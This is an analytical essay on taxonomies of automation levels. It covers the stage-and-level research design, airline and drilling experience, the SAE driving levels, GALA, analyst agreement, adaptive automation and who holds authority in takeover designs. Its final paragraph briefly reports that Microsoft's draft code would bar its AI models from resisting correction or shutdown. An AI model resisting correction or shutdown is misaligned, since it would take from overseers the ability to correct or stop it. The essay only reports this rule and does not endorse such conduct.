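It gives the first life-support experiment a tau of −.71 for awareness. The experiment had four conditions, including manual control, which form six pairs. If manual control comes out best and the three aids tie, three pairs go against automation and three are ties:

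τ = −3 / √(6 × 3) ≈ −.71

The wrong diagnosis produced this pattern. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly, while the aids did not differ significantly from one another. The value therefore probably reflects the difference between having an aid and having none. The students without an aid never saw a wrong diagnosis, so their result is weak evidence on whether a higher degree of automation does more harm than a lower one.

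Scoring this experiment as 0 would change the average tau for awareness from −.29 to −.23 and the one-tailed p value from about .05 to about .09. The other ten experiments may also need corrections, in either direction, so −.23 is not a better estimate. But the result is not secure, because it depends on how one experiment is coded.

Li and colleagues' experiment received −1 for awareness, the lowest possible value, and no value for return-to-manual performance. They say they studied performance and perceived workload, so the −1 probably comes from how people handled the failures. If so, explaining poor responses to failures by lost awareness would be circular here without a separate measure of awareness.

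In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them but could not report them correctly, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted the diagnosis anyway. Only four of the other 77 students could not recall everything they had checked.

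These answers partly support the meta-analysis, since most students who followed the wrong advice did not know the relevant readings. They also show that the same mistake can have different causes. A clearer display might help the four who looked at the readings but did not take them in, but not the one who noticed the contradiction and trusted the computer more.

### Crossing stage with level

To separate stage from level, researchers would have to vary each one while holding the other fixed. For the life-support task, four groups would be enough to start with:

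| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Lists three possible faults | Names one fault |
| Response | Lists three possible repairs | Names one repair |

All four groups would see the same gauges, and the messages from every aid would appear in the same place. The students would carry out every repair themselves, so all would get the same practice in stabilising the system. A fifth group could get messages naming both the fault and the repair, to show what a second aid adds.

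The response groups must not be able to work out the diagnosis from the advice. If every fault has its own repair, a recommendation to close the oxygen valve reveals that the valve is stuck open. The task therefore needs several faults that share a repair, and some faults whose best repair depends on other conditions, such as how much oxygen is left in the tank.

Changing the degree of automation can also change its reliability. The same program will usually be right more often when it lists three possibilities than when it names one, because the correct answer may be second on the list. To keep reliability equal, researchers would have to script the aids so that the list omits the right answer as often as the single suggestion is wrong.

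The automation's mistake also has to be the same in every group. It should come at the same time and concern the same fault, the same readings should reveal it, and following it should cause the same harm after the same delay. Separate groups would face a complete breakdown, since a blank screen and a wrong message test different things. The researchers would ask participants about the state of the system before the failure and score their response to the failure separately.

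Suppose that the groups then took these average times to recover:

| | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 40 s | 44 s |
| Response | 50 s | 70 s |

A conventional experiment might compare only the least automated aid with the most automated one and find a delay of 30 seconds. The full design separates the effects of level and stage. Raising the level adds 4 seconds for diagnosis and 20 for response, an average of 12. Moving to the later stage adds 10 seconds at the lower level and 26 at the higher one, an average of 18. With these figures, a designer could have the aid offer several repairs instead of one, which would avoid 20 of the 30 seconds while still helping with the response.

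Such an experiment would need about 150 people across its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of stage or level of 0.46 standard deviations, the size of the delay that Griffiths and colleagues found in air traffic control. If level had an effect of that size on response aids and none on diagnosis aids, confirming the difference would take about 600 people. Testing each person repeatedly would not remove the need for so many people, because a single failure can make people more careful with the next one.

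Some of the changes this design removes are part of what makes automation useful. For example, a computer that carries out repairs necessarily leaves people with fewer to do. A hospital or airline choosing between two finished products can reasonably ask only which one gives better results overall, and a conventional experiment may answer that. The crossed design matters more to engineers who can still change the product.

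### Closer matches since 2020

Recent experiments have come closest to this design in how they match failures across groups. In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), participants in a simulated submarine tracked other vessels, classified each one, marked where it would pass closest, and dived when necessary. One group worked without automation, a second received recommendations, and the automation acted for a third. Late in the task, the automation misclassified a vessel, giving the second group wrong advice and taking a wrong action for the third.

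Recommendations improved performance on the automated task and lowered workload, but people did worse on the tasks that weren't automated. When the automation acted for them, workload also fell, and performance on the automated task was perfect by default while the automation worked. This group did no worse than people without automation on the other tasks, situation awareness or return-to-manual performance. But they were less likely to notice the automation's mistake than people who received recommendations, and immediately after it they classified vessels less accurately than people without automation.

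"Recovery" covers both noticing that the automation is wrong and doing the job by hand. In this study, people with the most automation could do the job by hand as well as anyone, but often did not realise that they needed to. Practice in classifying vessels would not fix that, but a second system that checked the classifications might. The study's own measure of awareness showed no loss with the most automation, but under the meta-analysis's rule, a missed mistake would count as a loss.

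The two failures are still not fully matched. Someone who receives advice has to act on each classification and so has a reason to look at it, while someone whose computer acts for them can ignore it. This difference may be what makes the later stage risky, and if so, removing it would defeat the purpose. The experiment also varied the stage but not the level within each stage.

Griffiths and colleagues matched the failures in another way, by having both aids miss the same six conflicts between aircraft. But only the students with the less automated aid had to resolve the other 24 conflicts themselves, so the 12-second delay with the more automated aid could come from the stage of automation or from less practice. A third group could help to distinguish these explanations by using the more automated aid and also resolving 24 conflicts by hand in drills spread through the session. If the delay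 disappeared, air traffic managers could consider keeping the more automated aid and scheduling the drills.

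## Can working systems be given a level?

Experimenters build the aids they compare, so they know what each one does. Airlines, drilling companies and car makers have to grade existing equipment that often does several jobs at once.

Some systems seem easy to assign a level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens put the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain, at level 4 of the ten-level scale. It recommends one manoeuvre, which the pilot can ignore. They put a proposed system for combat aircraft at level 7, because it would take control automatically if the pilot did not act in time.

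Each of these systems makes one decision, in one kind of emergency, and always in the same way. This is close to the single decisive step that the 1978 table described. Even so, a second analyst could argue for level 6 in the combat case, because a pilot who pulls up early enough stops the automation from acting. The level depends on whether that counts as a veto.

### Grading an airliner

An airline crew beginning a descent can use at least four aids. The last column of the table gives one reasonable set of grades.

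| Aid | What it does | What the pilot does | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight management system | Works out where to start down and how fast to fly | Enters the route and restrictions, and checks the result | High for analysis, level 4 or 5 for choosing the path |
| Flight director | Shows how to pitch and bank to stay on the path | Follows the cue or ignores it | Level 4 for each correction |
| Autopilot | Moves the flight controls | Chooses its mode and watches it | High for action, but its share of the decisions depends on the mode |
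| Autothrottle | Adjusts the engines to hold a speed | Sets the speed or leaves that to the flight management system | High for action, but only for thrust |

Four aids that can each be on or off allow 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, although some would be pointless. Suppose one captain steers by hand, follows the flight director along the computed path, and lets the autothrottle hold the speed. Another captain dials in a heading and a rate of descent for the autopilot to hold, and sets the thrust by hand. The first captain has handed over most of the planning and kept the steering, while the second has done the reverse. Neither arrangement dominates the other, and giving both a middle level would hide the difference.

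Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reports that some aircraft operators recognise only three levels: flying by hand, engaging the autopilot and guiding it for short periods, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer engaged for hours. This scheme is easy to remember, but it puts the first captain at the lowest level, even though computers are choosing the path and controlling the speed.

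An aid's mode can also matter more than whether the aid is on. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds whatever rate of climb the pilot has set. At high altitude the engines may not have enough power for that rate, and the aircraft then slows down. In 2004 the crew of Pinnacle Airlines flight 3701 used this mode in a climb to 41,000 feet and reached that height in what US investigators called a critically low energy state. The aircraft later crashed. A log that recorded only "autopilot engaged" would have been the same if the crew had used a safer mode.

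Some cockpit automation does not operate the controls. In 2005 a Southwest Airlines jet overran a runway at Chicago Midway. Its pilots had calculated their landing distance on an onboard laptop without fully knowing the assumptions in its program. A scale based on the autopilot would not cover that laptop, however much the crew relied on it.

### Why several airlines gave up their levels

Airlines have tried to use levels in daily operations. A working group of aviation specialists examined the results in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a report published by the FAA. Several airlines had started with a policy that defined levels of automation as a simple, rigid hierarchy. After training crews and flying with the policy, they concluded that it assumed a linear order "that does not exist", because pilots select automated aids independently and in different combinations.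 They then rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

The difficulty mattered in practice because pilots can follow an instruction that refers to levels only if they can tell which level is higher. Some airlines required the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances, but the two captains in the example could not have used that rule to choose between their arrangements. Some policies told pilots to switch all the automation off when they were confused about what it was doing. The working group thought this might be too simple, because with certain designs it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

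The evidence comes mainly from interviews. The working group did not compare the safety records of airlines that kept their levels with those of airlines that dropped them, and it found no single policy best for everyone. Still, these airlines had a reason to make the levels work, since they had already written them into their procedures. An industry committee that advises the FAA later addressed the same problem in *Recommendation 16-10*, criticising policies that focused on specified levels instead of on managing the aircraft's path.

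Drilling engineers reached a similar view before building levels into their procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2014 Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop where Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger spoke about drilling automation. His technical section had discussed levels over its previous five or six meetings, including the 1978 scale and Endsley and Kaber's. He asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the section considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

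The engineers' silence is weak evidence, and the account comes from two critics of levels. But the engineers had spent several meetings on the idea, so they were familiar with it. Jamieson and Skraaning have seen the same difficulty in process plants, where protective devices, controllers and automatic routines all act on the same equipment. They call assigning an ordinal level to such a mixture speculative. For example, a plant might have a valve that closes by itself in an emergency, a pump that maintains a set flow, and a start-up program that waits for approval at every step. Each could plausibly be given a level, but there is no plausible level for the plant as a whole.

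These experiences are strongest as evidence against giving a whole cockpit or plant a single level. An engineer can still grade the emergency valve, as Parasuraman and his colleagues graded the ground proximity warning. Save's comparison of two collision avoidance systems, one in which the pilot flies the manoeuvre and one in which the autopilot does, also worked because it covered a single manoeuvre and graded each stage separately.

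### Six levels for cars

The best-known levels in everyday use are the six for cars, defined in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes technical standards, produced this edition jointly with ISO, the international standards body.

The levels concern what the standard calls the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to whatever is on the road. Choosing a destination is not part of it. A feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather.

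| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback if the feature cannot continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1. Driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Mostly driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | Car | Mostly driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | Car | Car | Person, when the car asks | Limited |
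| 4. High | Car | Car | Car | Limited |
| 5. Full | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a typically skilled driver could drive |

Parking aids show how engineers apply the table. A beeper and a screen showing the car's predicted path only inform the driver, so a car with either is at level 0. A feature that steers while the driver works the pedals is at level 1. If the car parks itself while the driver stands outside, watching for children and ready to stop it, the feature is at level 2. If nobody has to watch, it is at level 4.

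The last two features might have identical sensors and motors but differ in what the manufacturer has designed the car to do without supervision and what it tells the driver to do. SAE International therefore leaves the assignment to the manufacturer, and notes that the information needed to choose a level "cannot be empirically derived". A tester could not determine the level from measurements of the car's steering and braking on a test track.

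This makes the levels easier to assign than most others, because there is an official answer. It also means that a level describes intended roles, not what happens on the road. A driver who stops watching the road while level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A company can call a prototype taxi level 4 while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to brake.

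A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so a single journey can begin at level 0, continue at level 2 on the motorway and finish with a level 4 parking feature. "A level 4 car" is shorthand for a car with at least one level 4 feature, which may work only in one car park.

SAE International also excludes automation that acts only for a moment. Automatic emergency braking, electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance can intervene in a dangerous situation, but none takes over part of the driving for a sustained period. A car with all three is therefore at level 0, the same as a car with none of them. This makes sense if the levels describe the driver's continuing job, which emergency braking does not change, but less sense if they describe how much the car can do. By Parasuraman and his colleagues' reasoning, emergency braking would be at about level 7 of the ten-level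 scale.

Jamieson and Skraaning ask how well a taxonomy with such gaps can guide design and regulation. A regulator can require emergency braking by name, so the gap need not do harm. But the regulator should not treat a car's level as a summary of its safety equipment.

### Are the driving levels in order?

The 2018 edition of the standard described its levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning the numbers work like names. It also specified that the levels do not indicate merit, technical sophistication or the order in which companies should introduce them. The 2021 edition uses "Level or Category" in its headings.

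This is too weak in one respect, because levels 0 to 4 do rank the roles by dominance. At each step, the car takes over more of the driving and gives none back. Level 5 divides the work the same way as level 4 but removes the designed limits on where and when the car can drive.

SAE International acknowledges that its standard combines two separate questions, who drives and under what conditions, into one set of levels "for simplicity". As a result, the levels can mislead readers about how hard a system is to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 car that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. An accurate description needs both the level and the operational design domain (the conditions in which the feature is designed to work), except at levels 0 and 5, where the feature has no such limits.

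Most people who hear "level 4" overlook the second half of that description. A common complaint is that numbered levels make level 5 look like the goal and each lower level like a stage on the way. That ranking is of little use to a town deciding whether to buy shuttles, because two level 4 shuttles may differ in whether they can handle the town's hills, winter and cyclists.

### The case against level 2

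Canellas and Haga, who study people and automation in aviation and military operations, go further and argue that the levels themselves contribute to accidents. They mainly criticize level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. They call this "leftover allocation", because engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The driver has to watch for long periods, notice the rare event that the car cannot handle and respond at once, which people do badly.

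They tie the argument to crashes, counting six fatal accidents involving automated vehicles as of 2020, five of them in Teslas at level 2. They also cite a survey of 1,212 owners of cars with driver assistance, some of whom were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the system was on. The survey's researchers thought these owners might not understand the need to stay attentive.

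The research on monitoring supports their concern about level 2 systems, but it is less clear that the taxonomy is to blame. A manufacturer could have sold the same car with the same instructions even if nobody had numbered the levels. The accident count also does not account for miles driven or the crash rate of drivers without the system. SAE International presents its document as a description that imposes no requirements.

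Canellas and Haga's criticism is more convincing when the level has practical consequences. They point out that level 2 was the highest that many US states allowed without formal regulation. Suppose one level 2 car tracks the driver's eyes and slows down if they look away, while another only checks now and then for a hand on the wheel. The first gives the driver far more help with supervising, but those states would have allowed both without formal regulation. A regulator who relied on the level alone would miss the difference that matters most for this problem.

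### A shared vocabulary

SAE International defends its levels mainly as a common language. They are meant to make the driver's role clear, help lawmakers define what a rule covers, give engineers a framework for specifications, and save time in conversation. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a representative compares J3016 to a constitution that stays general while other documents add detailed terms for manoeuvres, testing and system architecture.

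*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how successive editions of the standard reflected what the industry was learning and helped it learn more. SAE published the report, so it is not an outside assessment, but the history shows that a vocabulary can improve without predicting how drivers will behave. For example, the word "conditional" can be useful in a contract even if nobody can infer a driver's reaction time from it.

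A common language also has to work for people who never read the 41-page document that defines it. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) were concerned about how clear the taxonomy is and whether it can accommodate new technology, so in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* they studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use it. They found that the media are one way it reaches people. News reports have room for a level's number but rarely for the conditions attached to it.

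The definitions above come from the April 2021 edition, and SAE has either issued a revision or is close to doing so. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for the joint document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. An agenda on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists "SAE J3016-2026" among the topics for an international meeting on automated driving in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

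### Schemes for other industries

Regulators elsewhere have also preferred a small number of levels. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance that divides AI applications into three levels: assistance to people, teaming between people and AI, and advanced automation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control rooms list five: manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation. In operation by consent, the automation acts when operators direct it to, while in operation by exception it runs largely by itself except in specified situations.

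Broad categories like these are easier to assign than ten fine ones, but each covers more kinds of system. The SESAR taxonomy for air traffic control instead has a longer list of levels for each stage.

Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, try to combine the advantages of both. Their team at Airbus had used several taxonomies on its own projects and found that even experts could have trouble telling some levels apart. GALA keeps the four stages and gives each of them the same six levels:

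- 0: the person works without automation.
- 1: the system performs a simple function under the person's control.
- 2: it performs a complex function under the person's control.
- 3: it works automatically while the person supervises.
- 4: it works automatically and the person can check on it.
- 5: it works automatically with no involvement from the person.

The analyst uses a decision tree and a set of questions to choose the level. Using the same level names at every stage makes the stages easier to compare, although the same level number at two stages need not mean the same amount of automation.

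Ruscio and colleagues try the framework on an arrival manager, a tool that gathers flight plans, radar data and weather, calculates a landing sequence, and advises the controller that an aircraft should, for example, lose two minutes. The controller approves the advice and instructs the pilot by voice. Ruscio and colleagues grade this as level 3 for acquisition, 5 for analysis, 2 for decisions and 0 for action.

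But the grade for analysis is open to argument. In GALA, levels 3, 4 and 5 of analysis can involve the same calculation. At level 3 the operator can change the criteria behind it, at level 4 the operator can see but not change them, and at level 5 the operator can do neither. An analyst has to know what is in the tool's settings menu to choose between these levels. If controllers can look up the rules behind the landing sequence, level 4 fits better than level 5.

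Levels 2 and 3 for acquiring information are also similar. At level 2 the filter follows the user's settings, while at level 3 it follows the designers' criteria, which the user can still modify. A filter with factory settings that controllers can change seems to fit both. One analyst might choose level 2 because controllers have final control over the settings, and another might choose level 3 because most controllers never change them.

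### Would two analysts agree?

A taxonomy is of limited use if a system's grade depends on who assigns it. The direct test is to have several analysts grade a system from the same description, without conferring, and compare the results. Ruscio and colleagues describe GALA as an initial version and set out plans for validating it. In the 2014 meta-analysis, two researchers checked a third's rankings, which can catch mistakes but does not provide three independent judgements.

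The percentage of matching grades can make agreement look better than it is, because analysts will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two analysts agree on 70% of systems. With two levels used equally often, they would agree on 50% by chance, so κ = (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40. With six levels used equally often, chance agreement is about 17% and κ is about 0.64. The same 70% is therefore a better result for the finer scheme, provided the analysts use all six levels.

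It is harder for analysts to agree on a system's full profile than on its level at a single stage. If two analysts agree 80% of the time at each of four stages, and their disagreements are independent, they will give a system the same full profile only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. That rate may be acceptable to a researcher who only needs to know whether a tool makes decisions, but it is too low for a regulator who attaches a legal requirement to a particular profile.

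Some disagreements would disappear if analysts first agreed on what they were grading. For an airliner, that means naming the function, the aids that are switched on and their modes. Other disagreements would remain because the definitions overlap, as with the controller's filter. A useful test would record the analysts' reasons as well as their grades, to distinguish disagreements that more training could reduce from those that require rewriting the definitions.

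High agreement on a system's level would not be enough by itself. Any two people can agree on a car's SAE level by looking up what the manufacturer declared, but their agreement does not show how well drivers will supervise the car.

### When the level changes during use

The level of some systems changes during use, so even an undisputed grade can go out of date within minutes. Researchers usually call automation *adaptive* if the system makes the change and *adaptable* if the person does. An adaptive system might respond to the situation, such as the number of aircraft in a sector, or to the operator's state, estimated from performance or signals such as heart rate.

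A level that varies could give people help when they are busy and leave them more of the work when they are not. A controller who handles quiet periods by hand gets practice and keeps track of the traffic, and the computer takes on more during the evening rush. A fixed level has to be a compromise between giving enough help at busy times and leaving the controller enough to do at quiet ones.

Ruscio and colleagues imagine an arrival manager that becomes more automated as traffic grows. The level for decisions could rise from 2 to 3 and the level for action from 0 to 4, while acquisition and analysis stay at levels 3 and 5. At the lower levels, the tool suggests delaying an aircraft by two minutes, and the controller must approve the suggestion and speak to the pilot before it takes effect. At the higher levels, the tool selects an instruction that takes effect unless the controller vetoes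 it, and sends the aircraft its arrival time directly.

With this change, a controller who ignores a bad suggestion rejects it in quiet traffic but accepts it in heavy traffic. Controllers would also have to start vetoing bad suggestions when they have the least time to check them. An adaptable version makes accidental acceptance less likely, because controllers who raise the level themselves are more likely to know the current level, but it gives them another task when they are already busy.

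A description of such a system therefore needs more than one profile. It has to include the range of levels, what triggers a change between them, who can refuse the change, and how the person finds out about it. SAE International avoids much of this by grading only the feature in use at the time. Each grade is correct for its moment, but the grades leave out the change between levels, which may be the hardest part for the driver.

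Airliner automation can already change mode without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft cannot stay on the planned descent path at the chosen speed. Airlines told the FAA working group that such changes were common. The group also found that investigators had cited errors in selecting modes in 27% of the accidents it reviewed. That figure shows that trained professionals can lose track of what their automation is set to do. It does not measure how much risk adaptive automation adds, because it covers pilots' own selections and has no comparison with aircraft whose modes never change by themselves.

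Newer cockpits display the active modes more clearly, and some airlines have pilots call out every mode change. The working group judged these measures only partly successful. Observers on normal flights found that even crews who made the correct callouts and checks could become confused. The crews who avoided confusion had worked out beforehand what the automation would do next and had briefed each other in more depth than their procedures required.

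## Does a level settle authority, autonomy and responsibility?

A crew can know which mode the autopilot is in without knowing whether the pilots or the computer should prevail when they disagree, or who will answer for the result. Levels seem to settle questions of authority and responsibility because researchers often define levels in those terms. The 2014 meta-analysis described a continuum on which the automation's "autonomy and responsibility" are highest at the top level and the person's physical and mental activity is highest at the bottom. The ten-level scale also mixes who decides, who may veto and who is told.

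Four things need separate names:

- *Authority* is the right to make, stop or overrule a decision.
- *Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person's involvement, although some authors use the word differently.
- *Responsibility* is having to answer for the outcome, whoever or whatever carried out the action.
- *Capability* is what a person or machine can actually do in the conditions and time available.

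Suppose a port has a barrier that closes the harbour mouth before a storm surge. A computer announces that the barrier will close in ten minutes, and closes it unless someone objects. This is level 6 of the ten-level scale. Each row of the table compares two level 6 barriers that differ in one respect.

| Difference | One barrier | Another barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The operator on duty can veto the closure | Only the harbour master can, so the operator has to phone |
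| Autonomy | The computer considers closing only when the operator requests a decision | The computer checks the forecasts all winter and starts countdowns by itself |
| Responsibility | The port must pay if the barrier damages a ship | The computer's supplier must pay, under its contract |
| Capability | The surge forecast is usually within 10 cm | The forecast is often wrong by 50 cm |

The port could change any of these without changing the level. It could rewrite the supplier's contract, for instance, without touching the computer.

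Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". In one sense, whoever closes the barrier is responsible for closing it, and this kind of responsibility passes to the computer as automation increases. But when a ship's owner asks who is responsible for the damage, they want to know who will pay. Even at level 10, where the computer has complete control, the payer will be a person or an organisation.

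### Who should have the final say when time is short?

Inagaki divides the ten levels into those that leave the final decision to a person and those that give it to the machine. His examples from aircraft and trains help show when a designer might let the machine decide.

One is an aircraft system that detects a sudden loss of cabin pressure, warns the crew and starts a countdown. If nobody vetoes it before the countdown ends, the aircraft makes an emergency descent. This is level 6. At level 5 the aircraft would wait for approval, which an unconscious crew could not give. The drawback of level 6 is that a crew too busy to veto a false alarm will get a descent it does not want. Ignoring other differences, level 6 is the better choice if:

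chance that the crew cannot answer a real alarm × harm of staying high > chance that the crew fails to veto a false alarm × harm of a needless descent

The best level therefore depends on what happens if the person does nothing, as well as on who usually makes the better decision.

ATS-P, a Japanese train protection system, brakes automatically when a train is going too fast for its distance from a stop signal, and the driver cannot veto it. Inagaki puts it at level 6.5, because the system informs the driver and acts at the same time. Giving the driver time to veto would use up braking distance, and a driver who has missed the signal is in a poor position to make that decision.

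His level 7 example is an aircraft system that corrects for unequal engine thrust. If the right engine fails and the nose starts to swing right, the system moves the rudder to counteract the swing. The pilots learn about the correction afterwards.

A rule that people must always have the final say would forbid both the train's automatic braking and the rudder correction. Yet neither system gives the machine authority over the whole journey; the pilots, for example, can still decide where to land. Authority, like the original ten levels, is clearer when assigned for one decision at a time.

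Giving the machine the final say can also backfire. Suppose a car at SAE level 2, where the driver must supervise, detects that the driver has stopped paying attention. If warnings do not help, the car could switch off its steering and speed control after a set time, which would hand the driving to the inattentive driver. Inagaki questions whether the car should have the authority to do this, since it might leave nobody in control of the vehicle.

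### Taking over at SAE level 3

At SAE level 3, the car does all the driving, including watching the road, but the person must take over when the car requests it. Inagaki doubts it is reasonable to expect this of people. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 333 metres at 120 km/h. In that time, someone who was not watching the road has to understand the traffic situation and start driving.

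Even professionals can fail when a machine automatically hands control back to them. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected at high altitude after the airspeed readings became inconsistent. The pilots then handled the aircraft incorrectly, and it crashed.

Inagaki also asks whether the person in a level 3 car has no duty to foresee and avoid harm, or could still be liable for negligence. The level alone cannot settle this, because it describes the role the manufacturer intended for the person. A court would have to decide whether a reasonable person could have performed that role in the time available.

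In 2018 Inagaki and Sheridan criticized the standard's 2016 edition, in which the car switches off its driving system an appropriate time after requesting a takeover. They compared this design with three others, using the ten-level scale to describe how the car hands over control.

| Message to the driver | Level of the handover | What happens if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Take over within a set time | The standard's basic version | The system switches off when the time is up, and nobody controls the car |
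| Take over, and the system will switch off once you have done so | 5 | The system keeps control and brings the car to a safe state |
| Take over within a set time, or refuse | 6 | The system switches off when the time is up, and nobody controls the car |
| Take over immediately, because the system is switching off now | 6.5 | Nobody controls the car from that moment |

If the driver actively refuses in the third design, the system keeps control and brings the car to a safe state.

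Inagaki and Sheridan ranked the designs by expected utility. The level 5 handover came first, followed by level 6, the basic version and level 6.5. To see why, suppose that four drivers in 100 would fail to take over in time, and that one of those four would refuse the handover if given the choice. The basic version leaves four cars uncontrolled, the level 6 version three, and the level 5 version none. The level 6.5 version leaves every car uncontrolled until its driver reacts.

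Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that the basic version of level 3 is irrational. But a car with the best handover does not fit level 3 as the 2016 edition defines it, because the system does not rely on the driver to respond. It does not fit level 4 either, because a level 4 car deals with the problem without requesting help. It does fit "High Automation" in the 2014 edition, in which the car requests help and continues if none comes. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore recommended widening level 3 to include this design or adding a level between 3 and 4.

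Their argument is strong when the car can reach a safe state by itself, because the manufacturer then has little reason to switch the system off when the driver is slow to respond. But some cars may be at level 3 because they cannot reach one reliably, for example after losing an important sensor. Changing who has authority over the handover would not give those cars that ability. The ranking is also calculated from assumptions about the outcomes, so it cannot show how often real drivers would respond.

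The problem is clearest if the driver appears to be asleep when the car needs help. The car could issue the request anyway, on the principle that failing to respond is the driver's fault. This might affect who pays for a crash, but it wouldn't help prevent one.

### Control and automation as two dimensions

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, treats human control and automation as two dimensions, so a system can be high on both. He disputes the single scale from manual to automatic, which suggests that people must lose control as automation increases. He admits that his own textbook had repeated the one-dimensional view.

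| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking | Surgical robots that help surgeons make more precise incisions |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

Shneiderman recommends both high human control and high automation for complex tasks that engineers do not yet understand well, but not for every task. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and many people play the piano because they enjoy mastering it themselves.

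Shneiderman also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of the first is MCAS, the flight control system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed that MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it manually. Pilots in that position may have the authority to overrule a system but not know how.

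Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could prevent. For example, an aircraft can block its pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. These devices deliberately take away a choice, and few people would want it back.

Defenders of a single scale can reply that Shneiderman's two dimensions mostly describe different decisions. A surgeon can decide where to cut while the robot controls the fine movement of the blade. Human control is then high and automation low in choosing where to cut, and the reverse may be true of the fine movement. A profile that gives each function its own level can already record this.

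This reply is right about many of his examples, but it does not cover the power to overrule. Two autopilots might do the same share of the routine work, each choosing and flying the same path, while only one lets the pilot override it by moving the controls. The ten-level scale includes a veto before the action, at level 6, but has no separate entry for taking over once the action has begun.

Before designers can measure "human control" in Shneiderman's framework, they also have to specify who controls what, and when. Shneiderman places pacemakers low on human control because nobody can approve each heartbeat. But a doctor chooses the settings, so human control is higher over months than over seconds.

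### Automation and technical autonomy

Some taxonomies use the second dimension to describe the machine's independence. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, found that earlier schemes dealt mainly with either who does what or how much freedom the technology has in doing its part. They put automation on one axis and what they call technical autonomy on the other, with five levels of each, giving 25 combinations.

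Technical autonomy in their sense is the machine's independence from the people who made and operate it. A system that works for a month without anyone's involvement could still be low on this axis if it always follows fixed rules, so their meaning differs from the one at the start of this section.

They give the example of a program that diagnoses patients. The program is more automated if it settles on one diagnosis and orders the medication itself than if it suggests several diagnoses. Separately, it has more technical autonomy if it collects data from networks and learns from earlier diagnoses than if it uses a fixed set of data and clearly defined rules.

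Two self-driving cars that drive with no human intervention are equally automated, but they can differ in technical autonomy. One might always respond to the same information in the same way, while the other changes its behaviour as it learns and exchanges information with other machines. Simmler and Frischknecht argue that a machine's technical autonomy affects how well people can predict, trace and explain its actions.

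If the first car hits a cyclist, investigators could feed the same information into the same program and see whether it makes the same mistake. With the second car, they would also need to know what it had learned by the day of the crash and what other machines had sent it, which may make it harder to decide whether the manufacturer, the owner or a supplier of data should be held responsible. A regulator can use the taxonomy to spot this difficulty, but the law still has to assign responsibility.

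The new axis also has a weakness, because it combines several properties that can vary independently. For example, a car may learn or follow fixed rules whether or not it is connected to other machines. Asking about learning and connections directly would be a better way to find out whether investigators can reproduce a mistake.

### When one scale is enough

A single scale is still enough when the question is only who selects the action. An experimenter might give every participant the same storm barrier, the same forecasts and the same right to stop the barrier, and vary only how much of the choice the computer makes. Authority, capability and responsibility then stay constant, so they cannot explain any difference in the results, and adding a scale for each would only complicate the report.

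A scale that measures only selection needs fewer than ten steps. Four might be enough: the person finds and chooses the action, the computer lists options, the computer recommends one, or the computer chooses. An experimenter who compares level 5 with level 7 of the original scale changes the person's authority, even if the computer selects the same action in both.

### Shutdown in Microsoft's draft code

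Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September 2026 for its MAI family of AI models, separates authority from the amount of work a machine does alone. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the draft would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown.

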